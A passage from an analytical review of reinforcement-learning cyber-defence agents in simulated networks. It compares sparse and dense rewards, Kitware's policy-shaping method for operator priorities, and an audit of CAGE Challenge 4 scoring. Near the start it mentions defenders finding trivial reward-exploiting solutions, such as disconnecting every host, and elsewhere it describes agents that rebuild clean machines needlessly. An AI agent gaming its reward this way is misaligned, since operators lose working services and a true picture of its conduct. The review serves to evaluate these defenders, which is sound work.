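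Andrew and colleagues penalised their own defender for its actions to rule out trivial solutions of this kind, such as disconnecting every host. Without the penalty, a trivial solution returned. When the defender moved first, the solution was instead to place decoys, which defenders trained on the sparse positive reward did on 99 steps out of 100. This kept the attacker out almost completely and would be much less disruptive than disconnecting every host, as long as a real intruder fell for the decoys.

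The dense rewards seem to have made the best policy harder to learn without changing which policy is best. When the attacker moves first, continual rebuilding also earns the maximum under the dense negative reward, since no host is compromised at the end of any step. It is still worthwhile under the complex version, where the penalty for a Restore is 0.5 points and leaving the entry host alone would lose 0.9 on average. But on the 10-host network, only 7 of the 25 defenders trained on the dense negative reward reached the best possible score, as did 5 of those trained on the complex version. All 25 trained on the sparse positive reward reached it. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how reliably defenders learn than of whether dense rewards give them the wrong priorities.

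Bates and colleagues also checked whether positive rewards caused the advantage. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that a defender got 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise, and the results on the 10-host network were about as good. This version penalises every step with a compromised host, so "sparse" may be a slightly misleading name. The advantage may come from using a reward that doesn't depend on how many hosts the attacker holds.

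### When a sparse reward works

Bates and colleagues' advice has two main conditions: a sparse reward has to match the defender's real goal, and the defender has to earn it often enough during training. They also note that every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so even an untrained defender earns some points at the beginning. They don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

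The second condition fails in an earlier version of the work, *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025). Because the defender moved before the attacker and had no decoys, a step could end with a clean network only if the attacker did nothing, which happened 10% of the time. In this setup, the dense reward led to better defence than the sparse positive one on networks of 10 or more hosts. With 50 hosts, the attacker held about 8 on average under the dense reward and 13 under the sparse one.

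The alternating order is the most realistic of the three, because real attackers don't wait their turn, and it also gave the worst results. On the 50-host network, the attacker held an average of 18 hosts under the sparse positive-negative reward, the best of the five rewards, and more than 31 under either dense reward. Results varied widely between training runs, and the best single defender held the attacker to about one host. The training algorithm also affected the results. With DQN, which learns a value for each action, the attacker held an average of fewer than 3 of the 50 hosts under the two positive sparse rewards across all three orders.

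A simulator can award a point for a clean network because it keeps a record of every host, but on a real network nobody can be sure that there is no intruder. The ground-truth score has the same limitation, and Bates and colleagues recommend it only for training and evaluation.

### Results in CAGE 2

The researchers repeated the comparison in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 that Emerson and colleagues built. It fixes several bugs and combines the eight decoy actions into one per host, which automatically places the strongest decoy. The attacker was B-line, which heads straight for the operational server. The table shows the scores, then the average number of actions and Impacts per 100-step episode.

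| Reward | Ground-truth score | Worst 5% | Restore | Remove | Decoy | Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 66.3 | 15.4 | 7.5 | 0.28 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 4.93 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 75.2 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 2.56 |
| Standard CAGE 2 reward | 1.41 | 2.02 | 85.6 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 0.03 |

The advantage of sparse rewards is much smaller here. The 95% confidence intervals for the sparse positive reward (1.24 to 1.34) and the standard reward (1.31 to 1.51) overlap slightly. In a summary for general readers, Bates and colleagues write that the advantage grows with the size and realism of the environment. It grew with network size in Yawning Titan but shrank in the more realistic simulator.

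The worst cases also conflict with the paper's description of sparse rewards as lower-risk. In the worst 5% of outcomes, the attacker held about three hosts under the two positive sparse rewards and two under the standard reward. In the main text, this measure covers the worst 5% of test episodes, but in an appendix it covers the worst 5% of policies. If the appendix is right, the figure could depend on only one or two of the 25 training runs.

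### Whether the conduct was better

The best evidence for the claim about conduct is where the defenders used Restore. Under the standard reward, 57 of the 86 Restores were on enterprise servers and 16 on user machines, whereas under the sparse positive reward, 63 of 66 were on user machines. The attacker gained root access to enterprise servers about 1.3 times per episode under the sparse positive reward, compared with 21.8 under the standard one. An incident responder would probably prefer to stop an intruder on the user machines and leave the servers running.

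Bates and colleagues attribute the difference to the relative weights in the standard reward, which give the defender little reason to clean user machines, even though the attacker must go through those machines to reach the servers.

But the operational server fared worse under the sparse positive reward. The attacker carried out an Impact about once every four episodes, compared with once every 33 under the standard reward. The researchers call this slightly elevated, but the factory's operator might consider it more serious, since that server keeps production running. The researchers suggest that more tuning could solve the problem. They also suggest that the best way to protect the server above all else may be to sacrifice enterprise hosts and keep the attacker stuck there, which they consider untenable in practice.

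Some intrusions may also have lasted a long time. The sparse positive defenders lost an average of 1.37 points per step, or 137 per episode, when the researchers rescored them with the standard reward. Restores account for about 66 of these points and Impacts for 3. Most of the other 68 presumably came from hosts where the attacker kept root access. The median loss was 0.97 per step, so a minority of very bad results probably raised the average.

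The claim that the sparse positive defenders used penalised actions sparingly is based on a comparison with weak defenders, which were trained on the standard reward and lost 0.99 points per step, or about 99 per episode. Kiely and colleagues report that the three leading competition entries lost roughly 11 to 14 points against the same attacker over the same number of steps. Each Restore carries a 1-point penalty, so those entries averaged at most about 14 Restores per episode, while the sparse positive defenders averaged 66.

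This comparison is rough because the competition used the original simulator. However, Emerson and colleagues ran six pairings of simple defenders and attackers in both versions and found almost identical scores. Training is a likelier reason for the gap, since Bates and colleagues did not tune the default settings. The standard reward can evidently produce defenders that rebuild far less than any in their experiment. Well-tuned defenders might rebuild even less under a sparse reward, but nobody has shown this.

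### Fewer intrusions, fewer rebuilds and good practice

In MiniCAGE, the sparse negative defenders used the fewest Restores but let the attacker compromise the most hosts, so a low Restore count does not by itself show that a defender is acting well. A defender with few intrusions and few Restores would clearly be better than one with many of both, but it could still fall short of incident-response guidance.

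The ground-truth score counts every host equally, so losing the operational server is no worse than losing an office computer. Under NIST's criteria, a responder would consider what each machine does. The score also favours a defender that rebuilds a host on suspicion over one that first looks for the intruder's other ways in, because the host still counts as compromised during each step of the investigation.

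The action counts don't show whether each rebuild was necessary. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) checked this for two CAGE 2 entries. A similar check here could have distinguished rebuilds of infected machines from rebuilds of clean ones.

Even without it, the totals suggest that the defender rarely investigates. It used Restore, Remove or Decoy in 89 of every 100 steps under the sparse positive reward and 95 under the standard one. That left at most 11 and 5 steps, respectively, for inspecting hosts, monitoring or waiting.

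The staff of a real organisation wouldn't regard 63 rebuilds of user machines as restraint either. Spread evenly over the four user machines that the attacker doesn't permanently hold, the rebuilds would hit each machine every six or seven steps. If a step lasted ten minutes, each of these employees would lose their computer about once an hour. Staff might tolerate this if they used virtual desktops that reset in seconds, but not if a rebuild took an afternoon.

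A designer could add a small penalty for Restore to the sparse positive reward, but would then have to decide how many rebuilds are as bad as one intrusion, the kind of weighting that sparse rewards were meant to avoid. The right number would differ between a factory and an office, so it may be more practical to let each operator adjust the defender's conduct after training.

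## Steering a trained defender towards an operator's priorities: the Kitware experiments

Kitware, a US software company, has tested a way for operators to change a defender's priorities without retraining it. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) call a defender aligned if it serves the objective its operator puts first (confidentiality, integrity or availability). Their method made defenders protect the servers tied to the chosen objective. But their alignment score follows almost automatically from the method's settings, and they report no ratings by practitioners.

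### Three objectives that can conflict

Confidentiality means only authorised people can read sensitive data. Integrity means nobody changes the data without permission, and availability means legitimate users can reach the services they need.

Suppose an intruder gets into a payroll database on the day employees submit their hours. Rebuilding the database server stops the intruder from copying or altering records, but employees can't use it in the meantime. Keeping it running lets them finish, but the intruder may be copying their bank details. An emergency service might accept that risk to avoid an interruption, while a company with valuable trade secrets might not.

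Kitware's simulated network has a similar payroll system. It comes from *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025), which added three critical servers to CAGE 2: an authentication server, a database server and a web server. In Kitware's version, an attack on the authentication server harms all three objectives, an attack on the database server harms confidentiality and availability, and an attack on the web server harms integrity and availability.

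### How the method works

The method, test-time policy shaping, starts with a defender already trained with PPO. The defender's policy stays fixed and assigns a probability to each possible action.

A second policy, the alignment policy, does not use the reward. For each action, a predictor estimates how much the action would contribute to each objective in the next step. The program then measures the distance, d, between those estimates and the best attainable ones, and makes the action's probability proportional to exp(−d). For three actions at distances of 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

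The defender chooses its action from a mixture of the two policies:

probability of an action = (1 − α) × learned policy + α × alignment policy

The operator sets α, the weight on the alignment policy, between 0 and 1. If the learned policy gives Restore a probability of 0.2 and the alignment policy gives it 0.9, then with α at 0.5 the mixture gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. Lowering α to 0.1 would reduce this to 0.27.

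In the adaptive version, α stays at 0 until the defender observes that the attacker has hit a server relevant to the chosen objective. It then jumps to 1 and returns to 0 once no such server is affected. The defender sees the damage only on the next step, so there is always a short delay.

### The experiments

Mujtaba and colleagues took the critical servers out of the CAGE 2 reward, so training did not reward the policy for protecting them. They used networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 hosts, with 3 to 12 critical servers and episodes of 200 to 500 steps. They trained new defenders for each network size, so the results don't show that a defender trained on one network can protect a larger one.

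Two of the attackers wander through the network, one looking for critical servers and the other for the operational server. Three more attackers, which the defenders never faced in training, go directly for the servers tied to one objective.

The alternative method was reward shaping, which builds the priority into the training, so an operator who changes priorities has to train a new defender. During training, the defender earns a bonus, λ, whenever its action helps the chosen objective.

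Removing the critical servers from the reward cleanly separates the two goals but makes the ordinary defender easy to beat. Few organisations would train a defender to ignore the server that handles every login. Cadet and colleagues had kept a 10-point penalty for an Impact on any critical server. Their best defender, which used decoys and recovered machines quickly, let through an average of 2 Impacts per episode, against 964 for a defender that only monitored. The case for steering therefore depends on priorities that change after training or that nobody knew beforehand.

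### What alignment costs in reward

The table shows results on the 16-host network against the wandering attacker that targets critical servers. Damage, which the researchers call the resilience drop, is the weighted harm to those servers, and 0 means no harm.

| Defender | Confidentiality first: alignment | Reward | Damage | Availability first: alignment | Reward | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
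| Monitoring only | 0.00 | −3,199 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Learned policy only | 0.00 | −588 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −588 | 0.61 |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 0.53 | −991 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −1,947 | 0.15 |
| Alignment policy only, α = 1 | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 | 1.00 | −5,492 | 0.09 |
| Adaptive α | 0.52 | −970 | 0.28 | 0.52 | −1,842 | 0.08 |
| Reward shaping, λ = 3 | 0.90 | −723 | 0.27 | 0.89 | −1,146 | 0.01 |

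When confidentiality is the top priority, raising α from 0 to 0.5 loses about 400 points and halves the damage. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 loses another 2,700 points but barely reduces the damage further. An operator would have little reason to set α to 1, even though that setting has a perfect alignment score.

At α = 1, the defender scores worse than one that only monitors. Restores can account for at most 200 of the lost points, one per step. Another possible reason is that an attacker left alone on a critical server keeps attacking it, which carries no penalty here, while an evicted attacker may move to machines where attacks are penalised. The results against the attacker that targets the operational server fit this explanation, because the defender at α = 1 scores better than monitoring alone in that case.

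The adaptive defender performs much like the fixed mixture at α = 0.5, except that it roughly halves the damage when availability is the priority. Its reward is 2% better when confidentiality is the priority and 5% better when availability is. On this small network, reward shaping leads to less damage and a higher reward than either.

### Where reward shaping failed

Reward shaping lost its advantage on larger networks. The next table gives its alignment scores for each objective at λ = 3, then compares the adaptive defender's reward under the availability objective with the reward from monitoring alone. The attacker is the same as before.

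| Hosts | Reward shaping: confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Adaptive reward, availability first | Monitoring-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 | −1,842 | −3,199 |
| 31 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.87 | −5,353 | −5,483 |
| 46 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.06 | −11,206 | −8,343 |
| 61 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.00 | −17,074 | −9,248 |

Reward shaping failed to protect availability on the largest network, where the critical servers suffered as much damage as under the ordinary learned policy (0.61). For confidentiality, the low alignment score is misleading. The shaped defender chose an aligned action on only 6% of steps, but damage was 0.35, close to the adaptive defender's 0.32, and its reward was about 300 points better.

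Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus became too rare or too weak for the defender to learn from as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673. They used the same training settings for every defender with a shaped reward, so better tuning might have helped. Dasgupta (2026), in *Improving Resilience Against Cyber-attacks via Reward-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, found that a shaped reward with information about each machine's importance sped up learning. The collapse may therefore be specific to the bonus and training set-up that Mujtaba and colleagues used.

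When availability was the top priority, the adaptive defender protected the critical servers on the largest network, reducing damage to 0.08. But it lost nearly twice as many points as a defender that took no action. An operator who asked for availability would probably be surprised by the state of the rest of the network.

These rewards can't be compared with competition scores. At α = 1, the defender on the 61-host network lost 47,764 points under availability. The published formula would deduct fewer than 40,000 even if the attacker fully controlled every machine and carried out an Impact on every step. The modified simulator presumably deducts points for each machine hit.

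### What the alignment score measures

The alignment score is the share of steps on which the defender chose an action that the researchers count as serving the chosen objective. The learned policy scores 0 and the alignment policy scores 1, so a mixture should score about

(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

At α = 0.5, every reported score was between 0.50 and 0.53, regardless of the network or attacker. Any network would produce such stable scores as long as the two policies kept scoring 0 and 1, but the researchers present the stability as evidence that the method works at larger scales. The damage figures are better evidence because they depend on what happened to the servers.

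Mujtaba and colleagues base alignment on damage prevented, so they credit the defender for preventing or repairing an attack on a critical server, but not if nobody attacked that server. Yet the alignment policy scored 1.00 over whole episodes, including the early steps before the attacker could have reached any critical server. The score apparently also counts some actions on servers that nobody has attacked, so it could reward needless rebuilds.

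The researchers also weighted each kind of damage, giving confidentiality 0.6 and the other two objectives 0.2 each, and counted damage to every server equally. They credit these weights to Cadet and colleagues, whose experiments used either equal weights or 0.8 for availability and 0.1 for each of the others. The table shows how the choice of weights affects the damage from one attack.

| Server attacked | Objectives harmed | Damage with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Damage with equal weights |
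|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | All three | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Database | Confidentiality, availability | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Web | Integrity, availability | 0.4 | 0.67 |

A defender that prioritises confidentiality leaves the web server exposed, while one that prioritises integrity leaves the database exposed. On the 16-host network at α = 1, damage was 0.27 with the confidentiality defender and 0.51 with the integrity defender, a ratio close to the 0.4 to 0.8 in the table. With equal weights, the two defenders might have looked about equally good.

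The measure also largely omits the conflict between rebuilding a server and keeping it running, because the damage formula counts the attacker's Impacts but not the downtime that the defender causes with Restore. Availability covers all three servers, so a defender that puts it first protects everything that the other two objectives require. As measured, prioritising availability therefore conflicts with protecting the rest of the network, but hardly at all with confidentiality.

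O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, came closer to the real conflict between security and user access. In their version of CAGE 2, a Restore shuts down any extra services the defender has started, and a separate score records how many services a simulated user can reach. They trained 11 defenders with different weights on security and access. The most security-focused defender averaged −687 for security and 2,360 for access, while the most access-focused averaged −4,577 and 5,498. An intermediate defender averaged −1,159 and 4,817, about twice the access of the most security-focused defender with a fairly small loss of security.

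This approach needs a training run for each setting, although an operator can then switch between the trained defenders during an attack. O'Driscoll and colleagues also trained a single model to follow whatever targets they gave it, but its behaviour hardly changed with the targets.

### Whether practitioners would agree

Mujtaba and colleagues did not report asking incident responders to judge the defenders' actions, set the weights or say which actions serve confidentiality. Their results therefore show how closely a defender follows the researchers' definition of an objective, which may differ from a practitioner's. The researchers list learning from human feedback as future work.

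The method's first version relied more on human judgement. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) used it to reduce behaviour such as deception and killing by agents in text-based games. They trained their predictors on scenes that people had labelled, and discarded those on which the labellers disagreed. A cyber version could use incident logs labelled by analysts, although analysts may disagree more often about how to label a rebuild than about how to label a killing.

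DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the cyber study under the same contract as Kitware's work for its In the Moment programme. Unlike the cyber study, the programme involves practitioners. It treats trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm (Turek, 2024). In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe a test with 64 military medical staff. They trusted a triage program somewhat more when its decisions resembled their own, with a correlation of about 0.2. When they had to choose between an aligned and an unaligned program, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

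Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes cybersecurity as the programme's second phase. A comparable test could show analysts the evidence a defender had at each step, ask what they would do, and then ask which defender they would let act alone. Even if analysts strongly preferred one defender, the evaluator would still have to check its actions against written guidance, because people may delegate to a program that shares their habits, including bad ones.

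### Explicit priorities or a fixed playbook

NIST doesn't weight its containment criteria, so someone has to decide how much an interruption matters compared with a data leak. Explicit priorities let the operator, who knows what the servers are for, make that decision and change it quickly. For example, a payroll manager could ask for availability until the salaries have gone out and confidentiality afterwards. A playbook would need a separate branch for payday, which somebody would have to think of in advance.

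But a mixture can't reliably forbid an action the way a playbook can. Suppose the alignment policy gives no probability to rebuilding the authentication server on payday, while the learned policy gives it 0.6. At α = 0.5, the defender still rebuilds the server 30% of the time. The weight is also hard to interpret. A weight of 0.5 means that the defender in effect tosses a coin at each step to decide which policy to follow, not that the two goals are equally important. Switching between policies could interrupt a response that takes several steps, such as inspecting a server before rebuilding it.

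The three objectives also leave out much of what practitioners care about, including evidence, authority and the intruder's other ways in. The adaptive version adjusts only after the attacker has hit a critical server, whereas a responder would want to act on earlier signs. Mujtaba and colleagues recognise this and suggest a rule that raises α at the first indicators of compromise.

Operators could combine the two approaches. A playbook would specify which actions the defender may take at each stage and which need a person's approval. The operator's priorities would then guide the defender's choice among the permitted actions. The action masks that Wilson and colleagues used could enforce the playbook's limits, provided the program applied them after mixing the policies.

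## What a benchmark score measures: an audit of CAGE Challenge 4

Researchers mostly compare CAGE 4 defenders by their average score, and sometimes also report the number of rebuilds. To check what these numbers measure, Rice and colleagues reran two published defenders and logged which actions the simulator carried out and, for one of the two, which hosts the attacker held. They found that a defender can lose twice as many points without doing anything different on the network, and that the same rebuilds can be judged mostly right or mostly wrong depending on how a correct rebuild is defined.

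Rice and colleagues originally built their logging tools to measure how much a human supervisor adds to a learned defender. They found that their early results depended on a quirk of the simulator, so they audited the benchmark first.

### The two reference defenders

One defender, H-MARL Expert, combines a hand-written rule with learned policies. The other, KEEP, is a team of five defenders described in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025).

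Many learned defenders receive the network as a fixed-length list, where each position always stands for the same host. If a host is added or the order changes, the policy no longer matches its input. KEEP treats the network as a graph, with hosts as points and their connections as lines. A neural network builds a description of each host from its own features and those of its neighbours, and the same function then rates every action on every host. A new host adds more actions to rate, so the defender needs no retraining.

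King and colleagues tested this idea in CAGE 2 by shuffling the order of all the hosts. The scores of their two most flexible designs changed by less than 2%. A third design, which still joined the hosts into a fixed list, scored about as badly as a defender that chose actions at random.

KEEP finished fifth of 14 in the CAGE 4 competition, the highest place for an entry that did not rely on hand-written heuristics. The four entries above it have no public code or trained networks, so later researchers have compared their own work with KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders they could run.

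Rice and colleagues reproduced both published scores. KEEP averaged −191.34 over four runs, against a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34, against −129.53. A defender that does nothing scores about −6,593, so both are clearly good at the game. Rice and colleagues question what people infer from the scores.

### Orders that the simulator drops

Under the CAGE 4 rules, a defender must wait until its current action is complete. If it sends another order too early, CybORG ignores the order without an error message and records a Sleep. CybORG's maintainers have said this is intentional, but CybORG still deducts one point if the ignored order was a Restore.

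If a defender orders a Restore and repeats the order on each of the next four steps, while the rebuild is still running, the simulator rebuilds the host once but deducts five points.

The challenge's documented observation doesn't include whether a defender is busy, so a defender that relies on it has to keep track of time on its own. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem with extra code that reads a busy signal from elsewhere in the simulator. Rice and colleagues switched this check off and ran both defenders on the same 100 episodes as before. The scores in the table come from single runs, so they differ a little from the averages above.

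| Defender | Score with the check | Score without it | Points lost | Charge for extra Restore orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 | 103.45 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 | 145.98 |

With H-MARL Expert, the simulator carried out the same actions in both versions at every step of all 100 episodes, yet one version lost more than twice as many points. KEEP's actions changed, because the check affects which random choices the policy makes, but the charge still accounts for the whole loss within the margin of error. Without their checks, the two defenders would have been 4.49 points apart instead of 50.89.

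The simulator also drops orders from anyone who tries to direct a defender from outside. Rice and colleagues wrote a supervisory rule that has access to the true state of the network and orders a Restore when the attacker controls a host. They tested it against Wrecker, an attacker that gains root access faster than the standard one and concentrates on doing damage. When the rule sent its orders immediately, the simulator carried out 60.5% of them for KEEP and only 35.8% for H-MARL Expert.

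H-MARL Expert's defenders were busy more of the time than KEEP's, which at first made H-MARL Expert seem harder to direct. The rule recovered 14% of the extra points that H-MARL Expert lost to Wrecker, compared with 49% for KEEP. When the rule instead waited until a defender was free, it recovered 59% for H-MARL Expert and 67% for KEEP.

A human operator could easily make the same mistake. NIST recommends that organisations let incident handlers select actions manually, but this is of little use if the system silently discards the handler's order. A better interface would reject the order visibly or keep it until the defender is free. Rice and colleagues tried the second option against Wrecker. With KEEP, it worked about as well as waiting to decide, and with H-MARL Expert it worked slightly worse.

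The problem has probably affected published work too. Rice and colleagues point to a language-model defender by Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), which often ordered an inspection while still setting up a decoy. The simulator would have dropped those orders.

### How much of a score comes from rebuilding

A defender loses one point for every Restore, even if it waits its turn. KEEP orders an average of 77.46 Restores per episode, which account for 41.4% of the points it loses. H-MARL Expert orders 37.20, which account for 27.3% of its loss. The difference in Restores makes up about 40 of the 51 points between their scores.

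The score does reflect a real difference in conduct here, since H-MARL Expert rebuilds less than half as often as KEEP. But a reader with only the scores and TTCP's reward tables, which don't list the charge, would probably conclude that H-MARL Expert was better at keeping users working or stopping attacks. The charge's share of the loss also depends on the attacker. Against Wrecker, it is only 6.6% for KEEP and 4.9% for H-MARL Expert.

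The penalty for Restore is defensible in itself. According to a note in the code, it represents the host's downtime, and CAGE 2 openly deducted the same amount. Singh and colleagues mention a Restore penalty in their paper, so at least one team knew about it. But CAGE 4 already deducts points when users can't work because a defender is rebuilding their machine, so it counts some of the downtime twice, and a dropped Restore causes no downtime.

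### How much of a score is chance

KEEP's defender picks each action at random, using probabilities set by its policy. The competition's evaluation script fixes the random numbers that generate the network and its events, but not the ones used to pick actions. Two evaluations of the same defender on the same scenarios can therefore give different scores.

To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 scenarios. Scores for the same scenario varied with a standard deviation of 59.39 points, while the differences between scenarios had a standard deviation of 21.03. The policy's random choices therefore account for

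59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) ≈ 88.9%

of the variation between episodes. This includes everything that followed from a different choice, such as the attacker's later moves. The estimate is fairly uncertain, with a 95% interval from 71.6% to 99.8%, and a few very variable episodes push it up. Without the five most variable ones, it falls to 72%.

The total standard deviation is about 63 points, so the standard error of an average over 100 episodes is 63 / √100 = 6.3 points. First and second place in the competition were 4.65 points apart, at −113.81 and −118.46. If both entries varied as much as KEEP, the standard error of the difference between them would be 6.3 × √2, or about 8.9 points, almost twice the gap. Each entry would have needed about 1,400 episodes for the gap to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

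The leading entries may have varied less than this, because they apparently relied on hand-written rules, which need not involve random choices. The leaderboard gives only one average per entry, so readers can't check this. The 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is too large to be sampling noise.

KEEP's performance also seems to depend partly on randomness. When Rice and colleagues made it always take its most probable action, its score fell from −187.32 to −552.22. This randomness is awkward for a reviewer, who would expect a responder to do much the same thing when given the same evidence twice. A log of one episode shows only one of the responses KEEP might have chosen.

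Retraining adds more variation. Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training program and trained the defender from scratch with three random seeds. After the same amount of training, the three versions averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. Only the last matched the released defender. A team that retrained KEEP once as a baseline could beat that baseline by more than 100 points through luck.

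### One defender, five figures for precision

Because a score measures little about conduct, some researchers also report recovery precision, the share of a defender's recoveries that were correct. Rice and colleagues calculated it for KEEP in two ways. They counted a recovery as correct by the true state if the attacker was on the host just before the action finished, and as correct by the evidence if the defender had received an alert about the host since last cleaning it.

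| Actions counted | Correct by true state | Correct by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Restore | 45.6% | 71.6% |
| Remove | 24.1% | 53.9% |
| Both together | 33.3% | – |

*ACDZero* (2026), by Li, Tang and colleagues, reports a sixth figure for KEEP, a precision of 61%, and gives its own defender 71%. According to Rice and colleagues, the paper doesn't state what counts as correct. Readers therefore can't tell whether its defender recovers hosts more accurately than KEEP, which scores from 24% to 72% depending on the criterion and the actions counted.

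The attacker was actually present on the hosts KEEP defends 18.9% of the time, so a defender that restored hosts at random would be right about that often. KEEP's Restores were right more than twice as often, but its Removes were only slightly better than chance. The CAGE 2 winner also used Remove mostly on hosts where there was nothing to delete.

KEEP completes about 77 Restores per episode. About 35 of them hit a host that actually had an intruder, and 42 hit a clean one. About 22 of the 77 were on hosts for which the defender had no outstanding alert. The real number may be higher, since the method sometimes counts a report of the defender's own last action as an alert. Restores without an alert are hard to justify, but some of them may have hit an intruder by luck. In runs where a supervisory rule worked alongside KEEP, hosts had no outstanding alert for about half of the time that intruders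 were on them.

Even if all 22 hit clean hosts, about 20 Restores per episode were still on hosts that had an alert but no intruder. Whether a responder would excuse them depends on how strong the alert was. In the same supervised runs, hosts had an outstanding alert 38% of the time, and the attacker was present for only 28.5% of that time. An intruder was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely as usual when a host had an alert. Under NIST's guidance, a team should verify an incident before acting on it.

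The evidence criterion also perversely favours slow defenders. An alert stays on the list until the defender cleans the host, so a slow defender accumulates flagged hosts. Eventually it can rebuild almost any host and count as correct.

A stricter criterion could accept a Restore only after a second alert or after Analyse had found a malicious file. It would be much closer to the guidance than either criterion in the table. One of the hand-written defenders that Rice and colleagues used as a control works this way, and inspects a host after its first alert.

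Even the true-state criterion is easy to get wrong. Rice and colleagues first read the host's state after the Restore had finished. By then every successful Restore had removed the intruder and so counted as a mistake, and KEEP's precision came out below 1%.

### More accurate rebuilds and a worse score

Rice and colleagues then tested whether better precision leads to a better score, using a version of their supervisory rule with no limit on interventions. Whenever a defender's part of the network contained a host under the attacker's control, the rule ordered a Restore on that host. Otherwise, KEEP chose the action. Because the rule relied on the true state of the network, it can be used to test the benchmark but could not be deployed as a defender.

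The table compares KEEP alone with two versions of the rule, all against the standard attacker. One version sent orders immediately, and the other waited until the defender was free. The last row adds the Restore penalty back to the score.

| | KEEP alone | Rule, orders sent immediately | Rule, orders held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −187.32 | −520.29 | −192.84 |
| Restores ordered per episode | 77 | 442 | 114 |
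| Restores correct by true state | 45.6% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Score without the Restore charge | −110 | −78 | −78 |

When the rule sent its orders immediately, 65.2% of the completed Restores were correct, but the rule trailed KEEP by 332.97 points and beat it in only one of 100 episodes. Almost all of the gap came from the Restore penalty. The rule issued about 402 orders per episode, of which the simulator carried out about 74.

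When the rule held back its orders, the simulator carried out exactly the same actions, and the gap shrank to 5.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The other 327 points were penalties for rebuilds that the simulator never carried out.

The comparison between KEEP and the held version is more useful for judging conduct. With the rule in place, the defenders rebuilt about 74 compromised hosts per episode, against 35 for KEEP alone, and rebuilt slightly fewer clean ones. But the score was no better, because the additional Restores lost about 37 points and saved about 31 elsewhere.

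Under the CAGE 4 reward, clearing those extra hosts was more or less a waste of effort, because most of the penalties depend on what happens to users, and an intruder who sits quietly on a host may not trigger any. A responder might still think the hosts were worth clearing, since on a real network that intruder could be copying files.

The rule isn't a good example of incident response either. Even with a precision of 100%, it would still rebuild each host as soon as it could, without first looking for the intruder's other ways in. CISA and its partners warn against acting this hastily.

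In one experiment, defenders that did exactly the same things on the network scored −136 and −282, and in another they scored −193 and −520. KEEP and the held rule behaved very differently but scored almost the same. An evaluator who wants to know whether a responder would approve of a defender therefore can't use its score, even as a rough guide to which of two defenders behaves better. A very bad score is still informative, because a defender that scores in the negative thousands is probably failing to protect the network.

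### A checklist for published results

Rice and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 result should disclose five things:

- **Artifact:** the exact trained network and version of the code, and whether the network is the released one or a retrained copy.
- **Sampling and spread:** whether the policy chose at random or took its likeliest action, the random seeds, the number of episodes, and what the reported spread measures.
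- **Criterion and scenario:** what the evaluator scored, by what rule and in which scenario. For a precision, this includes whether "correct" refers to the true state or the evidence.
- **Adversary:** which attacker the defender faced.
- **Counting:** whether the action counts refer to orders or to completed actions, how many Restores the defender ordered and completed, and whether all its orders went through the part of the simulator that charges for them.

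Rice and colleagues checked five published comparisons, including the leaderboard, against the first four items, and none covered all four. One of the five, by Qu, He and colleagues (2026), compares a team of seven defenders with results from the standard team of five. It also reports about 230 Restores per episode for its defenders, alongside a score of −146.2. If the simulator had penalized every Restore, the penalties alone would have pushed the score below −146.2. Either the reported score leaves out the penalties or the scored runs used far fewer Restores. Rice and colleagues had not asked Qu, He and colleagues which was the case, so there may be a simple explanation.

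The choice of attacker can matter more than any other item. H-MARL Expert scored −136.43 against the standard attacker and −842.76 against Wrecker. Smaller changes to the attacker can matter too. King and colleagues slowed CAGE 2's two active attackers by making them do nothing on about half their turns. This should have made the defender's job easier, but in the worst case the competition's winner lost about 20 times as many points as before. The winner had one policy for each attacker and mistook the slowed Meander for B-line.

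The checklist would make scores easier to compare, but a table could meet all five requirements and still give little indication of whether the defender acted well. Saving more data from each run would help more. The competition's script can already save each defender's observations and completed actions, and Rice and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's maintainers have it save the reward and the true state at every step as well. Anyone could then judge a published defender against both the true state and what the defender had observed, without building new tools. Rice and colleagues also ask the maintainers to reject orders to busy defenders explicitly, show defenders when they are busy, and deduct points only for orders that the simulator accepts.

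### Limits of the audit, and replies to it

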